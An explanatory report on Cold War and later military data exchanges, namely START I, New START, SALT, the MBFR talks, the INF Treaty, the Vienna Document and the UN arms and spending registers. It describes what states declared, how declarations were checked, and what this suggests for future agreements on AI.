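# Military data exchanges between rivals: START, the Vienna Document, UN arms reporting and their lessons for AI

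## What military data exchanges are, and how the three schemes differ

In a military data exchange, states tell one another what forces and weapons they have, on a fixed schedule and in a fixed format. The most detailed exchanges ran between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) under two treaties on strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons, START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010. European, North American and Central Asian states exchange data on their conventional forces under the Vienna Document, which dates from 1990. The United Nations runs two looser schemes, one in which members are asked to report their arms imports and exports each year, and another in which they are asked to report their military spending.

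In the nuclear exchanges, each government gave its rival information about weapons aimed at that rival, while keeping the same information from its own public. When the first New START exchange took place in 2011, Kristensen's *New START Data Exchange*, a post for the Federation of American Scientists, quoted a US official as saying, "All exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release."

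Part of this secrecy came from the treaty. Article VII of New START barred both governments from publishing geographic coordinates, site diagrams and the unique identifiers of individual weapons unless both agreed (the full text is in *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit). They could freely publish the aggregate numbers, a handful of national totals for missiles, bombers, launchers and warheads. Each side could also release other data on its own weapons, but needed the other's agreement to release what it had learned through the treaty. Similarly, Article VIII of START I let each party publish photographs and the original set of data, current as of 1 September 1990, but not coordinates or site diagrams (the text is in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*).

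How much the public saw therefore depended partly on what the two governments chose to release. Kristensen writes that under START I they published aggregate numbers twice a year, and that the United States would also give anyone who asked the much longer underlying document, which had entries for each weapon and facility. He had heard that Russian objections kept it from general publication. The official he quoted in 2011 was unsure that even broad totals would be published under New START. Those totals were published, though the two governments still gave each other far more data than they gave the public. The chronology in NTI's *New START Treaty* includes a US release from February 2018 that gave 1,350 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,444 for Russia.

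Neither treaty text explains why. A likely inference is that Moscow and Washington already knew much of this information from their satellites, so a list of coordinates would have told them less than it would have told a third country or a saboteur. Sharing the list with a rival still carried a risk, because a list that helps an inspector find a missile could also help an attacker target it. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also expose a state to attack or loss of advantage.

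### The basic terms

A declaration is a state's own statement to other states of what it holds. In the memorandum of understanding that accompanied START I, for example, each side listed the number, location and types of its missile launchers and heavy bombers, among other things, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. A data exchange is a set of declarations that parties make to one another on a fixed schedule and in a fixed format. The United States and Russia planned one every six months under New START. A treaty's accountable items are the missiles, launchers, bombers and other objects that it obliges a state to declare or count.

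Exchanged lists become outdated as missiles move and air forces retire bombers. Between scheduled exchanges, states therefore send messages called notifications to report changes or planned activities. Under START I, a party generally had five days to report a change in its data. The U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol* specifies that the message had to include the number and type of the items, their location and the date of the change. The parties sent these messages through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that keep the two governments in continuous contact, and the receiving side had an hour to acknowledge each one.

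A state has reason to doubt its rival's declarations, and one way to check them is from a distance. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which it uses to check another state's compliance. For example, an American satellite can photograph a Russian submarine base so that analysts can compare the boats in port with the declared fleet. Under both START treaties, each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide accountable items from them, although it could still keep missiles under shelters at their bases.

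Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are on a missile inside a silo. This is why there are on-site inspections, in which another party's inspectors visit a site to compare what is there with what was declared. On some New START visits, inspectors could count the warheads on one missile and compare that number with the declared figure.

A confidence-building measure is an agreed step, such as sharing information, that reduces suspicion without limiting forces. Under the Vienna Document, a state that plans an exercise with at least 9,000 troops tells the other participants beforehand, so that they do not mistake it for preparations for an attack.

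New START capped each side at 1,550 warheads by the treaty's counting rules, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so a false entry in the database could conceal a breach of those limits. A false entry in a confidence-building scheme misleads the neighbours, which may matter a great deal in a crisis, but it can't conceal a breach of a ceiling because there is none. This difference probably helps explain why the START parties set up such extensive verification. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes New START's monitoring as cheaper and simpler than START I's, but it still included detailed definitions, notifications, inspections, rules on the use of satellites, and an extensive database of numbers, types and locations.

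### Holdings and transfers

Holdings are the weapons a state possesses, and transfers are its imports and exports of weapons. The START treaties and the Vienna Document both deal with holdings, because a state worries about the forces its neighbour has, however the neighbour acquired them.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms, despite its name, mainly records trade in arms rather than the arms that states own. According to UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the General Assembly set it up in 1991 and requests annual reports on transfers of small arms and light weapons and of seven categories of major weapons, including battle tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. States can also report their holdings and what they buy from domestic producers as optional background.

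The UN's main request to states covers arms imports and exports. A country that builds 300 tanks in a year for its own army, and neither imports nor exports any, can therefore answer it completely and truthfully without mentioning them, while a small neighbour that imports ten second-hand tanks has ten to report. UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade. That is a real achievement for a voluntary scheme, but it is little guide to what states have in their arsenals. The gap between reported transfers and actual holdings should be widest for the large military powers that arm themselves, which are also the states whose holdings matter most to their rivals.

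The UN Report on Military Expenditures covers military spending rather than holdings or transfers. It grew out of failed proposals for agreed cuts in military budgets, and UNODA's *Military Expenditure* traces the reporting form to 1981. Governments can fill in a detailed standardised form or a simplified one, or give a single figure for the year. A state with no military spending can send a nil report. At a training workshop in April 2026, experts from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, an independent research body, showed officials how to prepare the report from budget documents that their governments had already published. The START exchange, by contrast, was valuable because it gave each side data that it could not simply look up.

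### Binding duties and voluntary requests

The schemes also differ in states' obligations to one another. New START was a ratified treaty whose main text, protocol and technical annexes were all legally binding. A party that wanted to leave had to give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events that it believed had jeopardised its supreme interests.

The Vienna Document is politically binding. Its 57 participants, the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), have committed to carry it out, but it is not a treaty and they did not ratify it. The current version, OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, took effect on 1 December 2011 and uses the phrase "politically binding commitments". States must still supply their data by 15 December each year, and one that misses the deadline must give the others an explanation and a new date, according to *The Vienna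 Document* (2023), a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

The Vienna Document has states report on their armed forces, but it is not a treaty and does not limit the size of those forces. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (von Arx 2012), in an OSCE yearbook, describes it as one of several complementary arrangements, alongside the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) and the Open Skies Treaty, which provided for observation flights. The CFE Treaty was legally binding and set ceilings on tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Under the Vienna Document, 9,000 troops is the threshold for notification, not a ceiling, and a state that reports its tanks correctly may own any number of them. The Arms Control Association notes that the participants did not intend later amendments to the document to replace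 the CFE Treaty, and that it still mainly covers ground forces.

The UN schemes impose no comparable duty. The General Assembly "requests" reports to the Register and the UN encourages members to report their spending, so a government that sends nothing has broken no promise. The scheme with the most legal force has not lasted the longest. New START ended on 5 February 2026, and its inspections had stopped in 2020 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia stopped implementing the Vienna Document in March 2022, but most of the other participants still apply it, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Both UN schemes continue. The comparison is slightly unfair because New START had a fixed term of ten years and allowed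 one extension of up to five, so it could not have run past February 2026 without a new agreement. But governments also have little reason to leave a scheme that places so few demands on them.

| Scheme | Parties | What states declare | Who sees it | Binding? | Checks on site? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union; later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in the Soviet Union's place | Holdings of strategic missiles, launchers and heavy bombers, with locations and technical data | The other parties; the public saw aggregate numbers, and more on request from the United States | Legally | Yes | Ended in 2009 |
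| New START | United States and Russia | Holdings of the same kinds of weapon, with locations, and the warheads on them | The other party; the public saw aggregate numbers | Legally | Yes, up to 18 inspections a year | Ended 5 February 2026, with no successor |
| Vienna Document | 57 OSCE states | Organisation, manpower and major weapons, mainly of ground forces; large exercises | The other participating states | Politically | Yes, by inspections and evaluation visits | In force, but Russia does not apply it |
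| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Open to all UN members | Transfers; holdings are optional | Anyone | No, the UN requests reports | No | Running |
| UN Report on Military Expenditures | Open to all UN members | Annual military spending | Anyone | No, the UN encourages reports | No | Running |

A replacement for New START does not look close. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement laid out no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of late 2026, no treaty obliges any of the three to tell the others how many nuclear weapons it has.

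Writers on AI agreements look to these cases because a treaty that relies on states to report their own AI systems or chips must deal with classified military programmes, and under START two rivals declared classified military holdings to each other. Russia, China and the United States were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which relayed a South China Morning Post report eight days before the Shenzhen summit. To check such a commitment, they would have to agree on what each must tell the others about systems it keeps secret.

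## How the Soviet Union came to hand over data on its weapons

In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to give other states a list of its forces or let them inspect those forces. In 1955 it turned down Open Skies, President Eisenhower's proposal for observation flights, and in 1957 it rejected an American plan to end nuclear tests under inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute most such failures to the transparency–security trade-off. American officials took a similar view in a secret 1963 government paper, which Coe and Vaynman cite in their online appendix. The officials thought the main Soviet worry was military, since inspectors might collect targets for an attack on Soviet weapons.

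In a 1959 disarmament proposal to the UN, Soviet diplomats argued that inspectors who arrived before disarmament was complete could use what they learned against the host country. They wanted to disarm in stages, with more inspection as disarmament went further.

The United States was not much keener on inspection than the Soviet Union. In 1964 it proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check. But US officials privately decided that Soviet visits to American production plants would not be in the US interest. They also thought they couldn't judge Soviet compliance without visiting Soviet plants, so the proposal led to no agreement.

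### SALT I and the American count of Soviet submarines

By the time of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced an agreement in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could make a deal without inspectors because satellites could reliably photograph missile silos and submarines, though not the missiles themselves. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, and each side relied on its own intelligence to count the other's.

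The two sides still had to agree on some numbers. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records their argument over Soviet submarines in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before the signing. The draft allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers, but above a certain baseline it would have to retire an old launcher for each new one it put to sea. A higher baseline would let it add more new submarines before retiring any old launchers.

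Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, claimed that the Soviet Union had 48 modern submarines with 16 launchers each, or 768 launchers in total. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, replied that the Americans counted 41 to 43 submarines. If the Americans were right, the Soviet figure would have let Moscow build five to seven extra submarines without giving anything up. Kissinger did not ask for proof. "If you like to say you have 48, that's your privilege," he said, and suggested that the agreement could leave out the current number.

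The two sides moved instead towards a baseline of 740 launchers, which included those on older nuclear-powered submarines as well as new ones. Kissinger counted about 70 other missiles on old diesel submarines, and offered to leave them out unless the Soviet Union fitted those submarines with modern missiles.

Throughout the meeting both delegations called the Soviet submarines by American class names. Smirnov had to ask whether "H-class" meant the old nuclear boats. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later explained this habit at a conference whose transcript is at the National Security Archive, a research institute. "We did not even know the names of our own weapons," he said of the Soviet diplomats. In his telegrams he wrote "Backfire" for a Soviet bomber because he had no Russian name for it. He had seen the plane only in a photograph in an American magazine. When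 he once asked why negotiators could not visit a factory or an airfield, he was told that these were top secret.

Soviet secrecy also kept details of the country's weapons from its own foreign ministry. This probably gave the armed forces a domestic reason to resist declarations. As long as only the generals knew the details, Dobrynin had no way to dispute their claims about which missiles the country could do without.

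### The SALT II data base

SALT II, signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, came with a memorandum in which the United States and Soviet Union (1979) agreed on how many strategic weapons each had on 1 November 1978, in ten categories. Each government also signed a separate statement of its own numbers on the day of the treaty. The table below gives the main categories. An ICBM is a land-based intercontinental missile and an SLBM is a submarine-launched one. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads that can hit separate targets.

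| Category | US, Nov 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| of which for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| of which for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
| Heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

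The Soviet government was now reporting changes in its forces as well as totals. Between the two dates, the number of its launchers for missiles with MIRVs rose by 32 on land and 16 at sea. But the data base omitted locations, names of missile types, warhead numbers and missiles in storage. Washington probably learned little from it, because the United States could already count most of what it contained by satellite.

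Its main use was to show that the two governments meant the same thing by each category. They did not agree on how to classify the Backfire, which the Soviet Union did not count as a heavy bomber. Two days before the signing, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement about the aircraft and confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty.

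The memorandum contains no Soviet explanation of why Moscow now agreed to state its numbers. A joint statement on future talks, signed the same day, still based verification on satellites and other national technical means, supplemented by cooperative measures. Soviet officials could therefore have defended the data base at home as a small addition to a method they had already accepted, and the addition let no foreigners onto Soviet bases.

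The two sides had promised to update the table when the treaty entered into force, but the treaty never did, because Carter gave up on Senate ratification. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, President Reagan declared in May 1986 that the Soviet Union had broken its political commitment to observe the SALT limits, and that the limits would no longer guide American decisions.

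### The Vienna talks and the missing 150,000 soldiers

Troops were much harder to agree on than missile silos. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in Vienna in October 1973. The talks covered forces in West Germany, the Low Countries, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The West wanted both alliances to cut to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops. The East wanted each to cut by the same percentage, about 17 percent, arguing that the two were already equal.

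According to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981), the West opened in November 1973 with an estimate of 925,000 Warsaw Pact ground troops against 777,000 of its own. The East gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000, over 150,000 fewer than Western estimates for the same date. In an August 1976 briefing, the CIA (1976) put the Pact at 950,000 and NATO at 790,000.

The missing 150,000 soldiers made up nearly all of the Warsaw Pact's supposed advantage. By the Eastern count, the Pact would have to withdraw 105,000 ground troops to reach the ceiling, not far from the 91,000 NATO would have to withdraw. By the Western count, the Pact's figure was more than 260,000. In June 1978 the East accepted the common ceiling in principle, but only if the West accepted Eastern data, so the concession settled little.

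Brady suggests that the two sides may have been counting different people, with the West including everyone in an army uniform and the East including everyone who did a job that normally belonged to the ground forces. Someone in army uniform who did other work could therefore appear only in the Western total, without either side lying. When the two alliances broke down their figures in March 1978, the gap was largest for Soviet and Polish forces. It was still about 150,000 after both sides updated their data in 1980.

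To find the cause, the West asked for figures on each division and a longer discussion of how each side counted. The East answered that the West was using the dispute to learn how Pact forces were organised. This objection had some merit, because the West could not promise that more detail would solve the problem, and the East might have revealed more about its army without settling the dispute.

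Western intelligence could not settle the matter either, because soldiers are harder to count from above than silos. A cover note to the CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* called manpower the principal "currency" of the talks and warned of inherent limits on detecting Pact violations and especially on proving them. Western estimates also changed. In 1974 the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) raised their joint estimate of Soviet tanks in the area from 8,600 to 9,100 (CIA and DIA 1974). NATO members did not always agree on the figures. Instructions in the CIA archive told American delegates to register a reservation if an allied conference voted for totals materially higher than those the conference had agreed in June.

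The West's package of December 1979 included inspections and declared entry and exit points where observers could watch troops come and go. By 1980 the East was willing to discuss "special procedures" to ensure that withdrawn troops stayed away, but it had proposed none itself. Inspectors would also have needed an agreed definition of a ground soldier before they could say which alliance's figure for Pact troops was right. Each alliance had a strong reason to keep its own figure, because the choice decided how many more troops than NATO the Pact would withdraw. The talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

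### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, abolished all American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range and some of shorter range. Satellites were less useful for verifying it than they had been for SALT, because crews could move the launcher of the Soviet SS-20, which could reach targets across Europe, at night and hide it.

In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections at any time and at any place connected with missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. According to the appendix by Coe and Vaynman, the Americans then began to worry that their own proposal might let Soviet inspectors learn about stealth technology or advanced radar. The CIA even recommended that the treaty have no on-site inspections.

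One Soviet factory made the problem especially awkward because it produced the SS-25, which the treaty allowed but which looked much like the banned SS-20. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers proposed an X-ray scanner at the factory gate that would measure the second stage through the missile's closed canister, so that inspectors could tell which missile was leaving without seeing how an SS-25 worked. The Soviet side remained wary of the device, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreed size.

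By 1987 the positions had partly reversed. Yuli Vorontsov, the head of the Soviet delegation, pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, whereas his government would let them inside. Some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs. But verification was still the main open question a month before the signing, and by then the United States wanted to keep some of its own sites off the list.

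The finished treaty combined satellite surveillance, reports from each government and on-site inspections, as START I later did for strategic weapons. Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the inspections put far fewer of its secrets at risk than the first American proposal would have.

### Why Moscow changed its mind

One explanation is that satellites had left little to hide. Dmitri Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, made this case to his Warsaw Pact colleagues in July 1988, when they were deciding whether to publish figures on their conventional forces. He said the enemy already knew the real numbers to within tens of thousands of men and thousands of tanks, so false ones would only show that the Pact was lying (*Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*, Roy Rosenzweig Center for History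 and New Media). Another general, Anatoly Gribkov, stressed that the Pact would publish only totals, with no breakdown by country or region, according to an extract from the Rosenzweig Center.

Yazov seems to have overestimated how much NATO knew. When the Pact published its figures in January 1989, it reported 59,500 tanks, where NATO had estimated 51,500, and 71,600 artillery pieces, where NATO had estimated 43,400, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. The two sides still disagreed about manpower, largely because the Pact counted navies and air forces and NATO did not. *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*, in the same newspaper, reported that General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, rejected the Pact's claim of rough parity. But one American official thought the figures were "in the right ballpark" for new talks, according to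 the newspaper's *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*.

Satellites also don't explain the timing well. They were good enough to verify SALT I in 1972, but Moscow refused to accept inspectors for more than a decade afterward. When it relented, the issue was mobile missiles, which satellites tracked poorly.

The historian Robert Service, whose account Coe and Vaynman draw on, puts more weight on the politicians around Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. In the summer of 1986 Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, began telling military leaders that American demands for inspection were harmless enough. At a Politburo meeting that August, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him.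 Shevardnadze later wrote that the old resistance had mostly been an attempt to hide weaknesses. Inspections could also help Gorbachev by giving him a better view of his own military and its factories. This fits Dobrynin's story that the foreign ministry had to learn about Soviet weapons from the Americans.

Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolai Detinov, who wrote a history of Soviet arms control decisions, give a less political explanation. By their account, several Soviet agencies reexamined the question in the mid-1980s and concluded that earlier fears of inspection were exaggerated. The American proposals had also become narrower by then, so they posed less risk than those the agencies had rejected in 1983.

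The prospect of real reductions also mattered. The INF Treaty would remove the American Pershing 2, which could hit the leadership in Moscow with very little warning. Bluth, who has studied Warsaw Pact archives on the MBFR talks, finds that Soviet military leaders thought the conventional balance was also shifting towards the West in the 1980s, which would have made cuts on both sides more attractive. The treaty also came close to meeting the condition Soviet diplomats had set in 1959, since inspectors would see missiles that were about to be destroyed.

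These accounts are more compatible than their different emphases suggest. Satellites and the scanner reduced what Moscow lost by being open, and the removal of the Pershing 2 gave it something in return. But the general staff still objected in August 1986, so the change probably also needed a leadership willing to overrule it.

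## What START and New START required each side to declare, and how it was checked

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their weapons and analysed them before signing START I on 31 July 1991. They had time to do this because they agreed in late 1990 that the lists would give figures as of 1 September that year. The two alliances at the Vienna troop talks had argued about their figures for more than a decade and never signed a treaty.

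The START I negotiators also found a way to sign without agreeing on every number. According to the analysis of the START I memorandum on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a figure's appearance in the memorandum did not mean that the other side accepted it. Either government could sign and still challenge an entry later, and the other could not object that signing had settled the matter. For each existing type of missile, however, the two sides had to agree on the number of warheads to attribute to it and its throw-weight (roughly the payload it could deliver), because these values determined how the treaty counted it.

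The Soviet Union listed 37 fixed launchers for missile tests, but the treaty allowed only 25, so by its own figures it had to destroy 12 before the treaty entered into force. Some entries were already out of date, such as a submarine with 12 launchers that the Soviet Union had eliminated before the signing.

### What the databases contained

New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011, kept much of the START I list but changed the rules for counting warheads. The main source on the treaty's database is *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary that the US government wrote for the Senate.

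| Information | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles and launchers | Numbers by base, with the fixed structures and support equipment for mobile missiles | Numbers by base |
| Submarine missiles and launchers | Numbers by base | Numbers by base |
| Heavy bombers | Numbers by base, including former heavy bombers | Numbers by base, both for bombers assigned there and for bombers there at the time |
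| Warheads on missiles | A set number for each type of missile | The number actually on deployed missiles |
| Warheads on bombers | A set number for each kind of bomber | One for each deployed bomber |
| Throw-weight | Yes | No |
| Technical data | Missiles, bombers and long-range nuclear cruise missiles | Missiles, and the features that distinguish versions of a bomber |
| Space launch sites and closed facilities | Yes | Yes |
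| Factories and test sites | Factories with resident foreign monitors; sites that made, stored or tested motors for mobile missiles | Production sites and sites for ground tests of rocket motors; no resident monitors |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile land-based missiles only | Every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber |
| Telemetry from test flights | Yes, on tape | Yes, for up to five launches a year |
| Site diagrams and photographs | Yes | Yes |

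The START I memorandum also listed the names each side used for the other's weapons, though the drafters mistakenly swapped the American names of two versions of the Soviet Bison bomber.

In the START I lists, a state wrote "NONE" where it had no items of a given kind. A dash meant the category did not apply, and a blank meant the data did not exist yet but the state would supply them later. To hide a whole class of launchers, a government would have had to write something false, because it could not skip the line.

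The negotiators limited how precise some of the data would be. Both treaties gave the positions of missile silos to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, and a minute of latitude is almost two kilometres. That is precise enough to help an analyst find a silo on a satellite image, but much too coarse for aiming a warhead at it. Under START I, if two sites within a minute of each other looked alike, the receiving side could ask how to tell them apart, and the owner had 15 days to reply.

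Both treaties also listed submarines under repair as being at their home bases, which kept shipyards out of the inspection system. The negotiators did not think they could protect sensitive equipment in a shipyard from inspectors, and satellites could generally keep track of the submarines anyway.

New START changed how warheads were counted, which made the declarations more accurate but harder to check. Under START I, according to the treaty text from the US State Department, each deployed missile counted as carrying the number of warheads that the memorandum listed for its type. If the memorandum listed eight, a missile of that type counted as eight even if it carried only four, so a rival could check the total mostly by counting missiles. Under New START, each side declared how many reentry vehicles (the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere) its missiles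 actually carried. Satellites cannot detect those, so checking the declarations depended more on inspectors.

Neither side kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons actually on board would have given zero. The negotiators instead agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. The US commentary defends this generous rule on the ground that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike.

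A unique identifier is a serial number of letters and digits that the owner puts on a weapon and reports to the other side. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* covered only missiles for mobile launchers, which are the hardest to track from above. New START extended the identifiers to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber.

Telemetry is the measurements a missile broadcasts during a test flight. Under New START, the two sides agreed each year on a number of launches, at most five, for which each would share this data. Because the treaty did not limit throw-weight, they had less need for flight data to check compliance, and the exchange may have mattered more as a gesture of openness.

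### Updates and notifications

The two governments had to exchange site diagrams within 45 days of signing New START, and their first full set of data within 45 days of its entry into force. The deadline for the data was 22 March 2011, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011). After that, each side sent a complete update every six months, normally with data as of 1 March or 1 September, according to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

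Between the six-monthly data exchanges, a government had five days to report most changes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The parties reported warhead numbers only in the exchanges themselves, so a state could load extra warheads in April and leave them out of its data until the autumn. It would still have to declare the current number to any inspectors who came in the meantime.

START I had 153 numbered notification formats, with a separate one for almost every event affecting a nuclear force. A state had to announce that it had begun digging a new silo within five days of doing so. It had to report a bomber's visit to another listed base if the visit lasted more than 24 hours. By 1 February each year, it sent non-binding plans for the size of its deployed force at the end of that year. States could also send messages to ask what a notification meant or to correct one, so a clerical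 error did not have to lead to an accusation of cheating.

*Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* gives two purposes for these notifications, which were to help a government understand what its satellites observed and to help it prepare inspections. Bugos (2022) reported in *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* that the two sides had exchanged 23,609 notifications under New START by 7 April 2022. That is an average of nearly six a day since the treaty took effect.

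START I let a state stop sending most notifications in a crisis. If it sent its mobile missiles and bombers away from their bases to protect them from attack, it could also suspend inspections. A separate agreement still required it to announce missile launches. Once the crisis ended, it had to supply fresh data in every category of the memorandum. The exemption makes sense, since reporting where a hidden missile is would make it easier to attack. But it also meant that the other side could lose much of its information when it was most worried.

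### One missile from factory to elimination

A Russian solid-fuelled missile for a road-mobile launcher shows how the system worked under New START.

New START required Russia to notify the United States at least 48 hours before a missile left the factory. American analysts could then look for it by satellite. The missile became an accountable item when it left. Under START I, foreign monitors had watched the gates of certain factories permanently, and a state had to give 90 days' notice before the first missile left a new factory, partly so that its rival could prepare to station monitors there. The 48-hour notice that replaced the monitors under New START cost less but gave the other side less information.

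The missile could then travel between declared sites for no more than 30 days, and Russia had to report the journey. Under START I, the *Protocol on Notifications* required the equivalent report within 48 hours of arrival. The report gave both sites, the dates, the means of transport and the missile's identifier.

When a crew at the base put the missile on its launcher, the missile became deployed, and Russia had five days to report the change. A deployed missile counted towards the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and its warheads counted towards the limit of 1,550. If the crew took the missile off for maintenance, both missile and launcher became non-deployed, and Russia had another five days to report that.

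New START let a mobile launcher deployed in the field go anywhere in Russia, because a mobile missile that an enemy cannot find is likely to survive a first strike and gives its owner less reason to fire early. START I had required more reporting of movements. When a state dispersed its mobile missiles in an exercise, it had to announce the exercise within 18 hours of the start and report the end within eight hours. If it moved a launcher to a different base, it had to give at least 24 hours' notice and confirm the arrival within 48 hours.

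The missile remained subject to the treaty until Russia had eliminated it by an agreed procedure and notified the United States, whose inspectors could check the result. Under START I, each side sent separate notifications of its intention to eliminate a missile, of the start of the work if no inspectors were present and, except for mobile missiles, of the work's completion.

A single notification was easy to fake, but the whole sequence was harder, because the other side would question a missile that turned up at a base without a factory notice, or that left one site and never arrived at another. Only satellites or spies could reveal a missile that was left out of every notification and kept away from declared sites.

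### What inspectors could check

Inspections could start 60 days after New START entered into force. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten Type One and eight Type Two. START I had allowed up to 15 inspections a year to check updated data, in addition to several other kinds.

A Type One visit took place at a base with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The hosts first told the inspectors what was there, including the number of reentry vehicles on the missiles. The inspectors could then check the number of weapons, look for undeclared ones, and inspect the front end of one missile. According to NTI, the hosts could cover the reentry vehicles, but each needed its own cover. The inspectors could therefore count them without learning how the other side built them.

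A missile can carry objects other than warheads, such as decoys or ballast. To stop a state from passing off a warhead as ballast, inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that these objects were not nuclear.

Inspectors also read the identifiers on missiles and could compare them with the database. If a number was missing from the database, or the missile was listed at a different location, they had evidence of a mistake or a violation. Without identifiers, inspectors could not have told a secret extra missile from a declared one of the same type.

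Type Two visits covered sites with only non-deployed weapons, and confirmed the conversions and eliminations a state had declared. Inspectors could also return to closed facilities to check that the owner had not secretly started using them again. When a state introduced a new type of missile, it had to exhibit one so the other side could confirm the declared measurements. Test bombers were exempt from inspection, so the treaty capped them at ten for each side.

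### The odds of catching an overloaded missile

Inspectors could open only one missile on each Type One visit, which sounds like very little when a country has hundreds. But random checks add up. Suppose that a share *p* of the missiles at a base carry more warheads than declared, and that inspectors pick one at random on each of *n* visits. The chance that one check misses is 1 − *p*. The chance that they all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one discovery is

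1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 10% of the missiles are overloaded and inspectors make ten visits, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The calculation assumes that the result of one visit does not affect the odds on the next, that the overloaded share stays at 10%, and that inspectors always recognise an overloaded missile when they open it. If the base had 50 missiles and the team never opened the same one twice, the chance would be slightly higher, about 69%. It would be lower if the hosts could guess which missile the team would choose, or could unload the extra warheads before it arrived.

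Ten visits were also the whole annual quota of Type One inspections, so inspectors who used them all on one base would see no other missile, submarine or bomber base that year. With only three visits to the base, the chance of finding an overloaded missile falls to 27%. It is more realistic to treat the ten visits as a sample of a country's entire missile force. The 65% figure still holds if 10% of that force is overloaded, every missile is equally likely to be picked, and none of the ten visits is to a bomber base, where there are no missiles to open.

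| Share of missiles overloaded | 3 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |

A small violation could easily last for years, but it would add few warheads. In a force of 400 missiles, putting two extra warheads on 1% of them adds eight warheads. Doing the same to 10% adds 80, about 5% of the treaty limit, but carries a 65% risk of discovery each year. That gain seems too small to justify the risk for a government that could lose the treaty if caught. Inspectors were therefore reasonably well placed to catch violations large enough to matter.

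### The first figures and some of the last

In the first exchange, the United States declared 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 1,537 on 521, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. Including non-deployed launchers and bombers, the United States had 1,124 and Russia had 865, both above the eventual limit of 800.

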